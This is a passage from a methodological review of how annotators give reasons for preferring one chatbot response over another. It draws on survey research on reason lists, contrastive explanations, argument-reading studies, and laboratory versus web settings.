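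One group heard each candidate explanation read aloud and said yes or no to it. The other two answered in their own words, and the interviewer matched what they said to the same list without reading it out. In one of these groups, interviewers could also ask for clarification. These are the results for advertising, among people who did not advertise:

| Reason | List read aloud | Own words, with clarification | Own words only |
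|---|---|---|---|
| Too expensive | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| Wouldn't help the business | 44% | 35% | 44% |
| Would bring more government inspections or audits | 14% | 7% | 9% |
| Business too new or small | 13% | 13% | 8% |
| Never thought about it | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| Too complicated or slow | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| Other | 7% | 12% | 5% |
| *Gave more than one reason* | *34%* | *18%* | *23%* |

The list made no difference to the most common reason. It mainly added less common ones, including some that people might not like to mention. Inspections were a sensitive subject because officials could use them to demand bribes. Distrust was another sensitive subject. Of those who heard the list, 30% said they did not share storage because they couldn't trust other businesses, compared with 10% and 14% of those who answered in their own words.

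Lau and McHenry suggest that hearing a reason read aloud makes it seem acceptable, and that saying "yes" is easier than volunteering it. They also admit that people may never have thought of the reason before hearing it. A third possibility, though probably not the main explanation, is that some people say yes to almost anything. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes this habit as more pronounced when an interviewer is present. But it should have made "too expensive" a more common answer along with the other reasons, and it didn't.

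However, the evidence for the sensitive reasons is weak. The storage question applied to only 113 people, so 30% of the list group was just 11 people. When Lau and McHenry compared all three groups, the differences for inspections and distrust fell just short of statistical significance. The result for suppliers was also less clear, since about 85% of each group said they were satisfied with their supplier.

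More importantly, nobody knew the true reasons. Lau and McHenry assumed that more admissions meant more honest answers, as researchers often do when asking about smoking or sex. Smokers know whether they smoke, but between 34% and 51% of those asked about storage said they had never thought about sharing it, so they had no earlier decision to explain. If they also agreed that other businesses were untrustworthy, they may well have formed that opinion during the interview.

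Lau and McHenry tentatively prefer lists, but they also raise the possibility that no format produces "true" reports. A question without a list may collect the reasons that come to mind easily, while a list collects reactions to issues people rarely consider. Both are worth having if the project keeps them separate, because a reason an annotator wrote unprompted is different evidence from one they accepted when somebody suggested it.

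#### What this could mean for annotators

Annotators may also have reasons they are embarrassed to write down, such as choosing a response because it was longer or because they agreed with its politics. If Lau and McHenry are right about permission, offering an option like "it was longer" could get annotators to admit such reasons. None of these studies tested this with annotators.

Listing a cause will not help people report it if they are unaware that it influenced them, like the shoppers in the stockings experiment. Annotators would probably seldom tick "it was on the right", whether or not the side had affected their choice, but would often tick "more accurate" because good annotators are supposed to care about accuracy.

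### What a list leaves out

A list can also hide reasons that people would otherwise have given. After the 2008 US presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to their vote. Some heard five issues and could volunteer another, while others had to name an issue themselves.

| | List of five | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| Named the economy | 58% | 35% |
| Named something not on the list | 8% | 43% |

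The list mostly replaced answers from outside it with answers on it, and hardly changed how the economy compared with the other four listed issues. If everyone who didn't give an answer from outside the list named one of the five issues on it, the economy made up about 63% of the listed answers in the first group and 61% in the second. A project meant only to rank the main reasons might therefore lose little by using a list, while one meant to find unexpected reasons would miss most of them.

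Voters could pick only one issue, so choosing a listed one meant leaving out their own. Annotators who can tick several reasons and add another don't have to make that choice. They might still stop after ticking a reasonable one, since adding their own takes extra work.

The open-ended replies in Hadler's study show that even a carefully prepared list can miss a lot. The lists came mostly from earlier research, such as a theory that divides love into intimacy, passion and commitment. In the replies, coders found nine themes that the lists had missed for life satisfaction, eight for relationships and nine for health, each mentioned by at least 20 people.

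*Open-ended versus Closed Probes* (Neuert, Meitinger and Behr, 2023) examined whether closed probes give the same insight into a survey question as open ones. It found significant differences in the variety of themes, how people interpreted the question, the number of themes per person and nonresponse. According to Hadler's review of this and similar work, open probes draw more varied and detailed replies, while closed probes produce more themes per person and fewer missing replies. The difference in the number of themes did not depend on sex or education, which is mildly reassuring for projects with a mixed group of annotators.

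Offering people a list of reasons can hide a problem that nobody expected. Singer and Couper (2017), in *Some Methodological Uses of Responses to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments*, describe asking people whether researchers could use paradata, the automatic records of how someone fills in a web survey. They had explained that they never tracked people's browsing, but this failed to reassure many of those who wrote a reason, who still worried that someone would tamper with their computer. Researchers who thought they had dealt with this worry might easily have left it off a list.

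#### Options that mean different things to different people

People who tick the same reason on a list can mean different things by it. After the 2004 US election, many voters picked "moral values" from a list as the most important factor in their vote. In a survey quoted by Mystery Pollster (2004), only 44% of these voters referred to social issues such as abortion and gay marriage when asked what they meant. Others meant the candidates' personal qualities, or spoke about religion and values in general.

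Coders would agree perfectly on who had ticked "moral values", even though people had ticked it for several different reasons. The same could happen if a list for annotators included "more helpful" or "better quality". One annotator might tick "more helpful" because a response gave the right president's name, and another because a response advised checking sources.

More specific options reduce this problem but can create another, because a vivid, concrete option can attract more people than the broader category that contains it. In 2002, Pew Research Center asked whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 34% chose foreign policy. When Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", 52% chose it, although it is only one part of foreign policy. For the same reason, a list that included "named the right president" next to "clearer" might get more ticks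 for accuracy.

### Do people write better reasons after seeing a list?

Some project teams hope to combine the two formats by showing annotators candidate explanations and then asking them to write in their own words. Hadler's experiment does not show that this works, because the participants who answered in a text box never saw the list. Few of the ticked answers were uninterpretable, but this is not evidence of what the people who ticked them would have written next.

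Offering possible reasons could make annotators' replies more or less specific. Seeing "more accurate" and "easier to read" could teach annotators what kind of reply is expected, so fewer would write "it's just better". But they might also copy the offered phrase closest to their own reason. "It was more accurate" is interpretable, but it is less specific than "Zuma isn't president any more", which an annotator might otherwise have written.

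Indirect evidence suggests that earlier material changes what people write about:

- Pew Research Center finds that people are much more likely to mention ideas from earlier closed questions when they later answer an open question on the same topic. It therefore generally puts such open questions near the beginning of a survey.
- Hadler cites a study by Tourangeau and colleagues in which people reported what they had eaten. Examples in the instructions affected written answers more than answers chosen from a list.
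- In Hadler's own experiment, more people wrote about their relationship after answering a question about it, yet the share of uninterpretable replies rose from 20% to 25%. The delay may have caused that rise, so the comparison cannot show whether the earlier question itself helped or harmed clarity.

All three concern changes in content. None shows that the replies became clearer, more specific or more faithful.

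A direct test would randomly give some annotators only a text box and others a list of reasons followed by the same box. Coders would judge the written text without seeing the ticks or knowing who had seen a list. They would need to measure specificity and copying as well as interpretability, because annotators who copied the list word for word would still score very well on interpretability. The list could also include a reason that was false of both responses, such as "it included a link" when neither did, because any annotator who repeated it would have taken it from the list.

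Showing annotators the rejected response could remind them of what they compared, but it could also suggest a contrast they had not noticed.

### Ways to reduce the problems

#### Changing the list

Bias from the order of the reasons is the easiest to address. Pew Research Center reports that people tend to choose items near the top of a list when they fill in a survey themselves, and later items when they hear the list by telephone. Showing each annotator the reasons in a different random order spreads this bias evenly across the reasons but does not remove it, so an individual annotator may still have ticked "more polite" because it came first. Randomising also does not help with reasons that are attractive wherever they appear, or with reasons missing from the list.

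An "other" box lets people add missing reasons, but few voters in the 2008 survey named an unlisted issue after hearing a list. A nearly empty "other" column is therefore not proof that the list is complete.

Building the list from people's own replies is more promising. Pew Research Center describes running a pilot with open questions and turning the most common answers into options. Singer and Couper explain that, for Schuman and Presser, the two main purposes of open questions were to make sure a questionnaire includes all the possible options and to avoid bias. The pilot should involve people like the eventual annotators. They should judge similar material, because reasons for preferring one summary to another may be of little use for comparisons of medical advice.

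A list built this way still leaves out rare reasons, and it can go out of date as the responses change. Schuman's idea of probing only a random part of the sample offers a check that takes little extra work. Most annotators could use the list while a few, chosen at random, wrote their reasons in an empty box. If new reasons appeared, the project could update the list. Comparing the two groups would also show which reasons were much more common when the project suggested them.

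Projects can also ask for a yes or no to each reason, as Lau and McHenry did, instead of letting people tick whichever they like. A 2019 Pew Research Center study found that this tends to give more accurate answers, especially on sensitive subjects. The yes-or-no format stops people from skipping the end of a list, but it takes longer and makes it easier to agree out of habit.

#### Changing when reasons appear

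A list of reasons also shows annotators what the project's designers consider a good response. Annotators who see "more accurate" and "better sourced" before choosing may start to judge by those standards. If the list appears only after they record a choice, it can't influence that choice, but people soon learn to expect the list, so it may still affect later choices.

Neuert and Lenzner tested a similar question with open probes. They randomly assigned 2,300 people to see two probes on the same page as the survey question, together on the next page, or on separate pages. No layout was clearly best for the quality of the replies. Layout also didn't change the distribution of answers to the main questions, except that people skipped some items more often when everything was on one page. This is only weak evidence that lists are harmless, because an empty text box reveals much less than a list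 does about what the researchers expect.

Neuert and Lenzner relay the advice that a survey asking for the reason on a new page should repeat the question and the person's answer there. For annotators, this would mean showing their choice again so that they have less to remember. They might still not remember why they made it, as Wu showed by swapping responses.

#### Adding structure without suggesting reasons

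Small changes to an answer box can affect how people reply without suggesting what to say. *Visual Design and Cognition in List-Style Open-Ended Questions in Web Probing* (Meitinger and Kunz, 2024) compared one large answer box with several small ones. With the small boxes, people named more themes, covered a greater variety, and wrote more concisely. Their themes were no less relevant, and they were no more likely to leave the question blank.

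With three small boxes labelled "reason", annotators would know to write short, separate points, and coders would not have to decide where one reason ends and the next begins. The boxes would clarify the format, as a list of possible reasons does, without suggesting a reason such as "more accurate". They would still imply that people should have several reasons. An annotator who chose the Ramaphosa answer only because it named the right president might add "polite" and "well written" to fill the other two boxes. Telling annotators that one reason is enough might help.

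The timing of the boxes also matters. *A Comparison of Three Designs for List-style Open-ended Questions in Web Surveys* (Kunz and Meitinger, 2022) tested two designs meant to improve on a fixed set of boxes. The follow-up design produced longer replies with more themes, but the dynamic design produced the shortest replies and the fewest themes of the three. The added burden on respondents was small in every version.

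Other evidence on follow-up questions is mixed. In *The Influence of Topic Interest and Interactive Probing on Responses*, Holland and Christian (2009) found that a follow-up question improved answers mainly from people who were very interested in the topic. Many people left the first question blank, and even more ignored the follow-up. Lau and McHenry found that trained interviewers who asked for clarification got no more reasons than those who didn't, and for two of the three topics they had more replies that fitted no category. Some of those replies may have been too detailed for the categories, but the interviewers did not write down people's words, so this can't be checked.

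## Does seeing the rival answers produce better reasons?

Most why-questions contain an unstated comparison. In a well-known story, a reporter asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that he does it because that is where the money is. His answer explains why he robs banks rather than, say, bakeries, but the reporter presumably wanted to know why he robs banks instead of working for a living.

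Philosophers call "Why this rather than that?" a contrastive question and call the "that" its foil. When an annotator compares two chatbot responses, the natural foil is the rejected response. Annotators who can still see it while they write their reasons should be more likely to explain the comparison that matters to the project.

### A different rival needs a different reason

In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than last year. It does not explain why India had a famine when another country with the same drought did not, but India's failure to store food might. Lipton's rule is roughly that a good answer cites a cause that was present in one case and had no counterpart in the other.

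The same rule applies to the South African example. Suppose the annotator always prefers GPT-4's answer, which names Ramaphosa and advises checking recent sources, but the rejected response varies:

| Rejected response | Could explain the preference | Could not explain it |
|---|---|---|
| "Jacob Zuma" | The right president, the advice, the greater length | |
| "Cyril Ramaphosa" | The advice, the greater length | The right president |
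| Ramaphosa's name and the same advice, followed by three paragraphs of history | The shorter length | The right president, the advice |

The chosen answer names the right president in every row, but that could be a reason for choosing it only in the first row. Length counts in favour of the chosen answer in two rows and against it in the third.

This lets projects catch some unfaithful rationales by reading them next to both responses. If a rationale praises something that the two responses share, it can't explain the preference, unless the annotator misread one of them. Praising something found in only one response is much weaker evidence that a rationale is faithful, because a different difference may explain the preference. Lipton accepts that real cases seldom have only one relevant difference, and the Zuma answer differs from GPT-4's in at least three ways.

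Lipton's rule describes what makes a good answer to a contrastive question, not whether people give better answers when they can see the foil. None of the studies below tested that directly by hiding the rejected answer from some people and showing it to others. Instead, they tested the effects of asking people to explain why the other options are wrong, asking them for reasons against their own choice, and showing them arguments for each side.

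### Two sets of explanations for the same questions

CommonsenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Two projects collected explanations for the same 10,962 of them.

The first collection, CoS-E, comes from *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019). Paid workers on Mechanical Turk saw the question, the options and the right answer, and had to say why that answer was the most appropriate. The second, ECQA, comes from *Explanations for CommonsenseQA* (Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues). Annotators at a private firm hired for the work saw the same information but had to write at least one fact about every option to show why it was right or wrong, then combine the facts into a paragraph.

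One question asks where a frisbee in play is likely to be, and offers "outside", "park", "roof", "tree" and "air". The CoS-E explanation is "A frisbee floats on air." The ECQA explanation describes a frisbee as a disc designed to skim through the air, and adds that it can be outside or in a park at any time but would be on a roof or in a tree only after play. A frisbee in play is usually outside too, and only the ECQA explanation, by comparing the options, shows why "outside" is not the best answer.

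For *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022), three crowdworkers judged each question in samples of 100 or 120 from both collections.

| | CoS-E | ECQA |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 7 words | 50 words |
| Added background knowledge | 30% | 86% |
| Preferred to a sentence that only restated the question and answer | 3% | 73% |
| Gave away the right answer to people who had not seen the question | 43% | 78% |

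One member of the team also read all 1,221 explanations in a separate portion of CoS-E and judged that 88% added no background knowledge. For instance, an explanation of where to find a cheap book reads "discount shop retail shop". Three colleagues independently coded 100 of the explanations, with a kappa of 0.65. The crowdworkers' ratings imply that a smaller share, 70%, added no background knowledge.

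It is tempting to conclude that making people refute the wrong answers produces better reasons. However, the projects differed in many other ways:

- ECQA's annotators worked for a firm with its own quality-control team. CoS-E relied mainly on automatic checks, such as a minimum of four words.
- ECQA required a fact for each of five options, so its explanations were bound to be longer, and longer explanations have more room for background knowledge.
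- ECQA gave all the questions about one concept to the same annotator, who could get to know the subject.

Both groups also saw all the options, so the comparison shows, at most, the effect of asking about the rival answers, not the effect of seeing them. Seeing them did affect some CoS-E workers. Many of their explanations mentioned a wrong option, and Rajani and colleagues found that these workers were explaining the right answer by ruling out the others, although nobody had asked them to.

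Judges of ECQA's quality gave full marks to the facts supporting the right answer in 83% of cases, but to the facts against the wrong answers in only 67%. Some of the refutations are empty or false. To explain why adults use glue sticks in an office, one annotator wrote that "Adults don't go to classroom and school", which is false because teachers do. Refuting a plausible rival, such as "outside" for the frisbee, can make an explanation clearer, but annotators who have to refute four options will probably pad some of their refutations.

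When people compare two chatbot responses, each response has only one rival, so padding should be less of a problem. But annotators in both projects explained answers they were given rather than their own choices, so the results can't show whether thinking about a rival makes rationales more faithful.

### Asking for reasons against one's own choice

Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, studied people's reasons for their own labels. They recruited 332 people on Prolific to label ten film reviews as positive or negative and highlight the words that supported their chosen label. In one phase, some participants also had to highlight words that suggested the opposite label.

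The typical participant highlighted 10% to 13% of the words for the chosen label and another 3.5% to 4.8% for the opposite one. Ordinary highlighting would have missed this second set, so the extra request collected new information. However, participants agreed less on which words supported the opposite label. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that works like kappa for any number of people, was 0.19 to 0.26 for those highlights and 0.27 to 0.29 for the chosen label.

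Some of the opposing evidence was also dubious. One review called a film the worst the writer had ever seen and warned "Madsen fans" to stay away. In two conditions, seven out of 18 people marked "Madsen fans" as a sign that the review was positive. In a review that called a story "not very interesting", people marked the whole phrase as negative and the word "interesting" as positive. More than 70% of participants in two conditions marked at least one word as both positive and negative. A model trained on these highlights without the surrounding words would learn that the reviewer found the story interesting.

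Compared with labelling alone, highlighting words for one side took about 2.5 times as long, and highlighting words for both sides took about 3.8 times as long. Yet people who highlighted both sides agreed no more on the evidence for the chosen label than people who highlighted only one.

#### Considering the opposite

Reasons against a choice may be more useful for judging how sure someone should be. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. They chose an answer and gave the probability that it was right, from 50% to 100%.

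People are well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers they are 80% sure of turn out to be right. The researchers grouped answers by stated confidence and calculated

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k\,(p_k - c_k)^2$$

where $N$ is the total number of answers, $n_k$ is the number in group $k$, $p_k$ is the confidence people stated and $c_k$ is the share they got right. Perfect calibration gives 0. The square root of $C$ is easier to interpret, because it is the typical gap between confidence and accuracy.

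In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions normally. For another ten questions, they first listed every reason they could think of for and against each answer. In the second experiment, people chose an answer, wrote only one or two reasons, and then stated their confidence. The table converts the published scores into typical gaps.

| Reasons requested | Gap without reasons | Gap with reasons |
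|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers | 15 points | 7 points |
| One reason for the chosen answer | 14 points | 13 points |
| One reason against the chosen answer | 12 points | 9 points |
| One of each | 11 points | 8 points |

Listing all the reasons helped most, reducing people's average overconfidence from nine percentage points to three. Writing a single reason for the chosen answer, which is roughly what most annotation projects ask for, made almost no difference, probably because people already had such a reason in mind.

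Koriat and colleagues concluded that only reasons against the chosen answer helped in the second experiment, because no other improvement was statistically significant. The table makes this look less certain, since people who wrote one reason for their answer and one against it improved by about as much, though not significantly. On the other hand, another 44 people who wrote a reason for each answer before choosing did not improve at all.

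People found it hard to argue against their own answers. The researchers excluded 11 of the 66 people asked to do this because they wrote mostly reasons supporting their answers. When people gave both a supporting and an opposing reason, the opposing one was often just a doubt about the supporting one. In the first experiment, people's confidence rose with the strength of their main reason for the chosen answer (correlation 0.66) but was unrelated to the strength of their main reason for the rejected answer (0.00).

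*Known Unknowns* (2015) lists considering the alternative as one of the successful ways to reduce overconfidence. But lawyers who thought up reasons they might miss their goals in a case did not make better-calibrated predictions.

Many projects ask annotators how strongly they prefer a response, and asking them to name one good thing about the rejected response might make those ratings more realistic. Koriat and colleagues did not judge the quality of the reasons people wrote, so their experiments provide no evidence that the reasons would improve. A project would also need to store points in favour of the rejected response separately from the reasons for rejecting it, because a point like "The other one was shorter" may be fair but doesn't explain the annotator's choice.

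### Ready-made arguments for each answer

Annotators who struggle to think of arguments for the other side could read some instead. A person or a language model would write the best case for each answer, and the annotator would judge between them. Researchers have studied this mainly as a way for people to check answers on subjects they know little about.

#### Arguments written by people

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read passages of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction stories, and argue for either the right answer to a question or a tempting wrong one. Each argument came with one to three quotations from the passage. Writers earned a bonus whenever they convinced a judge.

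The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question, too little time to read the passage. Sometimes they saw only the passage, sometimes the passage and the quotations for both answers, and sometimes the arguments as well. They were least accurate with the passage alone and most accurate with the quotations but no arguments.

The quotations helped even though half of them came from writers defending a wrong answer. Judges could click on a quotation to jump to the relevant part of the story, so even a misleading one showed them where to look. A quarter of the judges surveyed afterwards said they distrusted the arguments, which provided someone else's interpretation of the same material.

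Parrish and colleagues suggest that the arguments might have been more useful if the writers had responded to each other. Each writer made a case without addressing the opposing one, so judges had to work out where the two conflicted. The time limit may also have mattered, although judges typically finished with more than 30 seconds left, and pilot tests with limits of 60 to 120 seconds gave similar results.

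#### Arguments when a model has already answered

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report two studies from Modulo Research. In the first, 192 people each answered four difficult questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They guessed an answer, questioned a language model about the problem, and answered again. Before the conversation, half of them read two arguments written by a model, one for each possible answer. The model's own answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

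Reading both arguments did not clearly improve overall accuracy. People who read them ended with 73% of answers right, compared with 69% for people who did not and 75% for the model alone. But reading the arguments made people defer less to the model. The odds they gave the model's answer typically rose about threefold from start to end, compared with about fivefold for people who had not read the arguments.

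When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate, and there was no matching loss when it was right. This is the most encouraging result for showing both sides, but it is not strong evidence, because the researchers had not planned the comparison and each person faced only one question that the model got wrong. Across both groups, people answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly, and in 20 of those cases the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation.

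Reading the arguments also worsened people's Brier scores, which measure how far their stated probabilities were from the truth. Recchia and colleagues point out that the model was usually right, so people who confidently deferred to it scored well. Showing both arguments would probably help a project most where the model is often wrong.

In the second study, 106 freelancers saw a model's answer and reasoning, with no opposing argument, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half also got a list from the model of things to look up. The list did not help, as people averaged 73% with it and 74% without it. In both groups, researching made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. They apparently noticed whatever supported the answer they had already seen, and an annotator who checks facts after forming a preference could do the same.

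#### Arguments about everyday life

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested whether people are harder to sway on subjects they already understand. They used 100 questions about common sense and social situations. For each question, GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against the right answer, and did the same for a wrong answer. One question asked where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The right answer was "bedroom", and the argument against it was that people in many households share their bedrooms.

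People then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. The researchers collected 3,000 ratings and compared them with 1,000 from an earlier study in which people had seen no arguments.

| Arguments shown | Social: right | Social: wrong | Gap | General: right | General: wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
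| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

People rated an answer 0.6 to 1.1 points higher after reading an argument for it than after reading an argument against it, whether the answer was right or wrong. The gap between ratings of right and wrong answers was smaller in every condition with arguments, including the one with both sides, than among people who read no arguments.

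Right answers got lower ratings with a supporting argument than with none. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes it look doubtful, because people don't usually defend what nobody disputes. The drop may also reflect a difference between participants, since the ratings without arguments came from an earlier group. If the later group avoided the ends of the scale, ratings would fall for right answers and rise for wrong ones in just this way. That can't explain the large differences between ratings with arguments for and against an answer, since those ratings all came from the new study.

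### Help with reasoning or persuasion?

An argument helps people reason if it makes them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and only persuades them if it moves them towards whichever answer it supports. By this standard, the arguments about everyday life mostly persuaded. The arguments in the first Modulo Research study may have helped, because people caught more of the model's mistakes without rejecting more of its correct answers. If people had just trusted the model less, they would also have caught more mistakes, but they should have rejected more correct answers too.

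The standard is hard to apply when annotators choose between two poems, because there are no right answers to count. A project could still randomly assign each annotator to see only the argument for the first poem or only the argument for the second. If annotators tended to prefer the poem whose argument they saw, the data would partly measure how persuasive the arguments were. Showing everyone both arguments would not solve the problem if one was better written than the other.

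Persuasion could also change an annotator's rationale without changing their choice. An annotator who already preferred a poem for its rhythm might read an argument praising its imagery and then write "vivid imagery", much as someone might borrow a reason from a list. The rationale would be true of the poem but unfaithful to why the annotator preferred it. If a language model had written the argument, the project would record a model-generated reason as a human one.

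Showing the rejected response carries less of this risk because annotators still have to find the differences themselves. Showing quotations from both responses carries a risk somewhere in between. Quotations direct attention to particular passages, which can mislead if the selection is one-sided, but annotators still decide what the passages show.

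## Do people explain themselves better in a supervised, focused setting?

Showing annotators the rejected response helps only if they read it. In a laboratory with a researcher nearby, most people would probably read both responses before explaining a choice, while at home they might only skim them. People may therefore give better reasons in the laboratory. But a laboratory session differs from a task at home in many ways, and few studies can separate the effects of these differences.

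### What makes up a setting

Web respondents choose where, when and on what device they answer (Ságvári and Stefkovics, 2026, *How do people answer web surveys?*). These choices affect how noisy their surroundings are, who can see the screen and what else they do at the same time. Comparisons between a laboratory and an online task usually involve even more differences, including whether an interviewer is present, who takes part, what participants earn and what they did just before.

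| Part of the setting | How it could change a rationale |
|---|---|
| Place | In a quiet room, annotators can easily reread both responses. In an office, they may avoid writing anything a colleague might see. |
| Interviewer | An interviewer can ask what "better" means, but may also make annotators reluctant to admit that they guessed. |
| Distraction | If the phone rings just after a choice, the annotator may forget the reason for it. |
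| Device | Typing on a phone is slow, and two long responses may not fit on its screen together. |
| Recruitment | Students, local residents and full-time crowdworkers know different things and have had different amounts of practice. |
| Pay | A fixed payment per task rewards speed. Fear of losing it discourages blank boxes but does nothing to make the replies true. |
| Preceding task | Fifty comparisons can tire people out, and a recent question can suggest a reason. |

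The last of these already has some support, because some people who answered Hadler's delayed probes apparently borrowed a theme from a question they had seen in between.

### Interviews and web surveys

Survey researchers often test draft questions in cognitive interviews, where an interviewer asks people how they understood a question and why they answered as they did. Two German studies used similar follow-up questions (probes) in both interviews and web surveys.

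Meitinger and Behr (2016), in *Comparing Cognitive Interviewing and Online Probing*, asked people how proud they were of Germany in ten respects, such as its history and its social security system. They then used follow-up questions, or probes, to ask why people had chosen their answer or what they had been thinking of. Interviewers put 15 prepared probes to each of 20 people and could add their own. The 532 web respondents got three each, so 105 to 110 people saw each probe. Lenzner and Neuert (2017), in *Pretesting Survey Questions Via Web Probing*, made a similar comparison using four questions about citizenship and national identity, with 20 interviewees and 508 web respondents.

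| | Interviews | Web survey |
|---|---|---|
| **Pride in Germany** | | |
| Average length of a usable reply | 47 words | 12 words |
| Missing or unusable replies | Almost none | 10.5% to 31.4%, depending on the probe |
| Average themes per usable reply | 1.6 to 1.9 | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Kinds of problem found in the questions | 17 | 12 |
| **Citizenship and identity** | | |
| Missing or unusable replies | Almost none | 14% |
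| Questions that needed revising | All four | All four, with the same revisions |

Interviewees used about four times as many words as web respondents but named hardly any more themes. People talk faster than they type, and they hesitate and repeat themselves, so a long spoken reply may contain no more than a short written one. But the theme counts come from three probes about what people had in mind, and might look different for probes about their reasons. The counts also exclude unusable replies, which makes the web survey look slightly better than it was.

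The clearest advantage of the interviews is that almost every reply was usable. Saying nothing is much more awkward when an interviewer is sitting opposite. In the web survey on national pride, 7.6% to 17.3% of people, depending on the probe, refused to answer or left the box blank.

**Neither study randomly assigned people to an interview or the web.** Meitinger and Behr recruited their interviewees around the city of Mannheim and their web respondents through a national panel. They encouraged the interviewees to point out flaws in the questions, but asked the web respondents only for their opinions. Lenzner and Neuert drew their two groups from different pools, more than seven months apart, and paid €30 for an hour's interview but €5 for a 25-minute survey. We therefore can't attribute the whole difference to the interviewer.

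Recruitment alone could explain some of the differences in content. When asked which groups they had in mind when judging whether Germany treats everyone fairly, 70% of interviewees mentioned ethnic minorities, compared with 28% of web respondents. Meitinger and Behr point out that 39% of Mannheim's residents have a migration background. Those interviewees may have explained their thinking well, but a researcher who generalised from them would misjudge what most Germans have in mind.

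Interviewers' follow-up questions uncovered only 8% of the problems found in the interviews, while 22% came from remarks people made before the interviewer had asked any probe. Web respondents had nowhere to put such remarks. This probably also explains why, in Lenzner and Neuert's study, the term "civil disobedience" was unfamiliar to 30% of interviewees but apparently to only 5% of web respondents. Interviewees often said they were unsure what it meant before giving a sensible guess, whereas web respondents may have typed only the guess.

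Lenzner and Neuert conclude that web probes can replace interviews for testing questions, and their evidence supports that. Someone revising a question only has to discover a problem once, so losing 14% of the replies does little harm when hundreds remain. Missing replies do more harm in annotation projects, because each missing reason belongs to a particular comparison. The people who don't give a reason may also be the ones who paid the least attention to the choice.

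Neither study tested whether the replies were faithful. Supervision doesn't guarantee that they are, since the shoppers in the stockings experiment explained their choices to an interviewer in person and none of them mentioned the stockings' position.

### Noise, multitasking and devices

In *Do distractions during web survey completion affect data quality?*, Wenz (2021) invited 261 students to a laboratory at the University of Essex and randomly assigned them to one of three conditions to isolate the effect of distraction. The students filled in a web questionnaire while four people played a noisy word-guessing game in the middle of the room, while listening to a pop music programme through headphones, or in quiet. In each condition, about half the students used a PC and the rest used a tablet.

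Between 24% and 36% of the students in the noisy groups said they felt very distracted, compared with at most 5% of those working in quiet. But none of Wenz's ten measures of data quality differed significantly between the distracted students and the rest.

Only one of the ten concerned free text, and it measured length. Students described their hobbies and explained a real choice they had made, to study their subject at Essex. Their two replies together averaged 158 characters in quiet and 142 with distraction. With a sample this size, the true effect of distraction could be anything from about 49 characters fewer to 16 more. Wenz did not code what the students wrote, so we can't tell from this experiment whether distraction made their reasons vaguer.

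Distracted students did worse on two other measures, though either difference could be due to chance. Forty percent of them missed an instruction hidden in a long paragraph, compared with 31% of the others. They also got an average of 2.35 of three trick questions wrong, compared with 2.11. Both differences are in the direction one would expect if distraction makes people read less carefully. Explaining a choice of degree takes little reading, and most students have probably done it many times. An annotator comparing two unfamiliar responses has to read and remember much more, so distraction might do more harm in that task.

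Device type affected answer length more than the noise did. Wenz's figures give averages of about 169 characters for students using a PC and 125 for those using a tablet, although a few very long replies may have raised the PC average. Annotators who find typing awkward may leave out a second reason, though shorter text is not necessarily worse.

Outside a laboratory, people choose their own distractions. In Ságvári and Stefkovics's survey of 2,000 Hungarians, about 60% answered in less than ideal conditions, such as on a small screen, with other people nearby or while watching television. These conditions had little connection with the usual measures of response quality. The exception was a group of extreme multitaskers, 9% of the sample, most of whom were doing manual work while answering. Their odds of skipping questions were 1.6 times those of people answering at home with few distractions.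 The survey did not measure the quality of written replies.

Décieux (2022), in *Sequential On-Device Multitasking within Online Surveys*, used software that detected when respondents switched to something else on the same device. A quarter did, and switching was significantly related to data quality. This doesn't prove that switching causes bad answers, because people who care little about a survey might both switch and answer carelessly. Some switching could even improve annotators' work, such as leaving the page to look up who is president of South Africa.

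### Preparing people before they choose

A project could try to direct annotators' attention before they start, rather than remove distractions. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tested a procedure called AXLE with 104 Prolific workers in the US and Canada. Each worker rated how harmful ten ambiguous posts were and wrote a rationale for each rating. One of the posts was "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable."

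Before rating any posts, 60 of the workers read a short description of a public dispute, such as an angry town meeting about housing for migrants. They then discussed with a language model how their own lives related to the dispute, usually over five turns. The model turned their replies into a first-person account of their experience, which they could reread while rating the posts. The other 44 workers rated the posts without this preparation. Munir and colleagues do not report assigning workers to the two groups at random.

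The results for rationales come from a smaller sample of 240 rationales by 24 workers, 12 from each group. Two people coded whether each rationale drew on the writer's own standpoint, meaning a personal experience, group membership, or familiarity with the kind of rhetoric in the post.

| | No preparation | AXLE |
|---|---|---|
| Rationales drawing on the writer's own standpoint | 20.8% | 50.8% |
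| Rationales relying only on the wording of the post | 40.8% | 12.5% |
| Average length of rationales (all 104 workers) | 62.5 words | 62.7 words |
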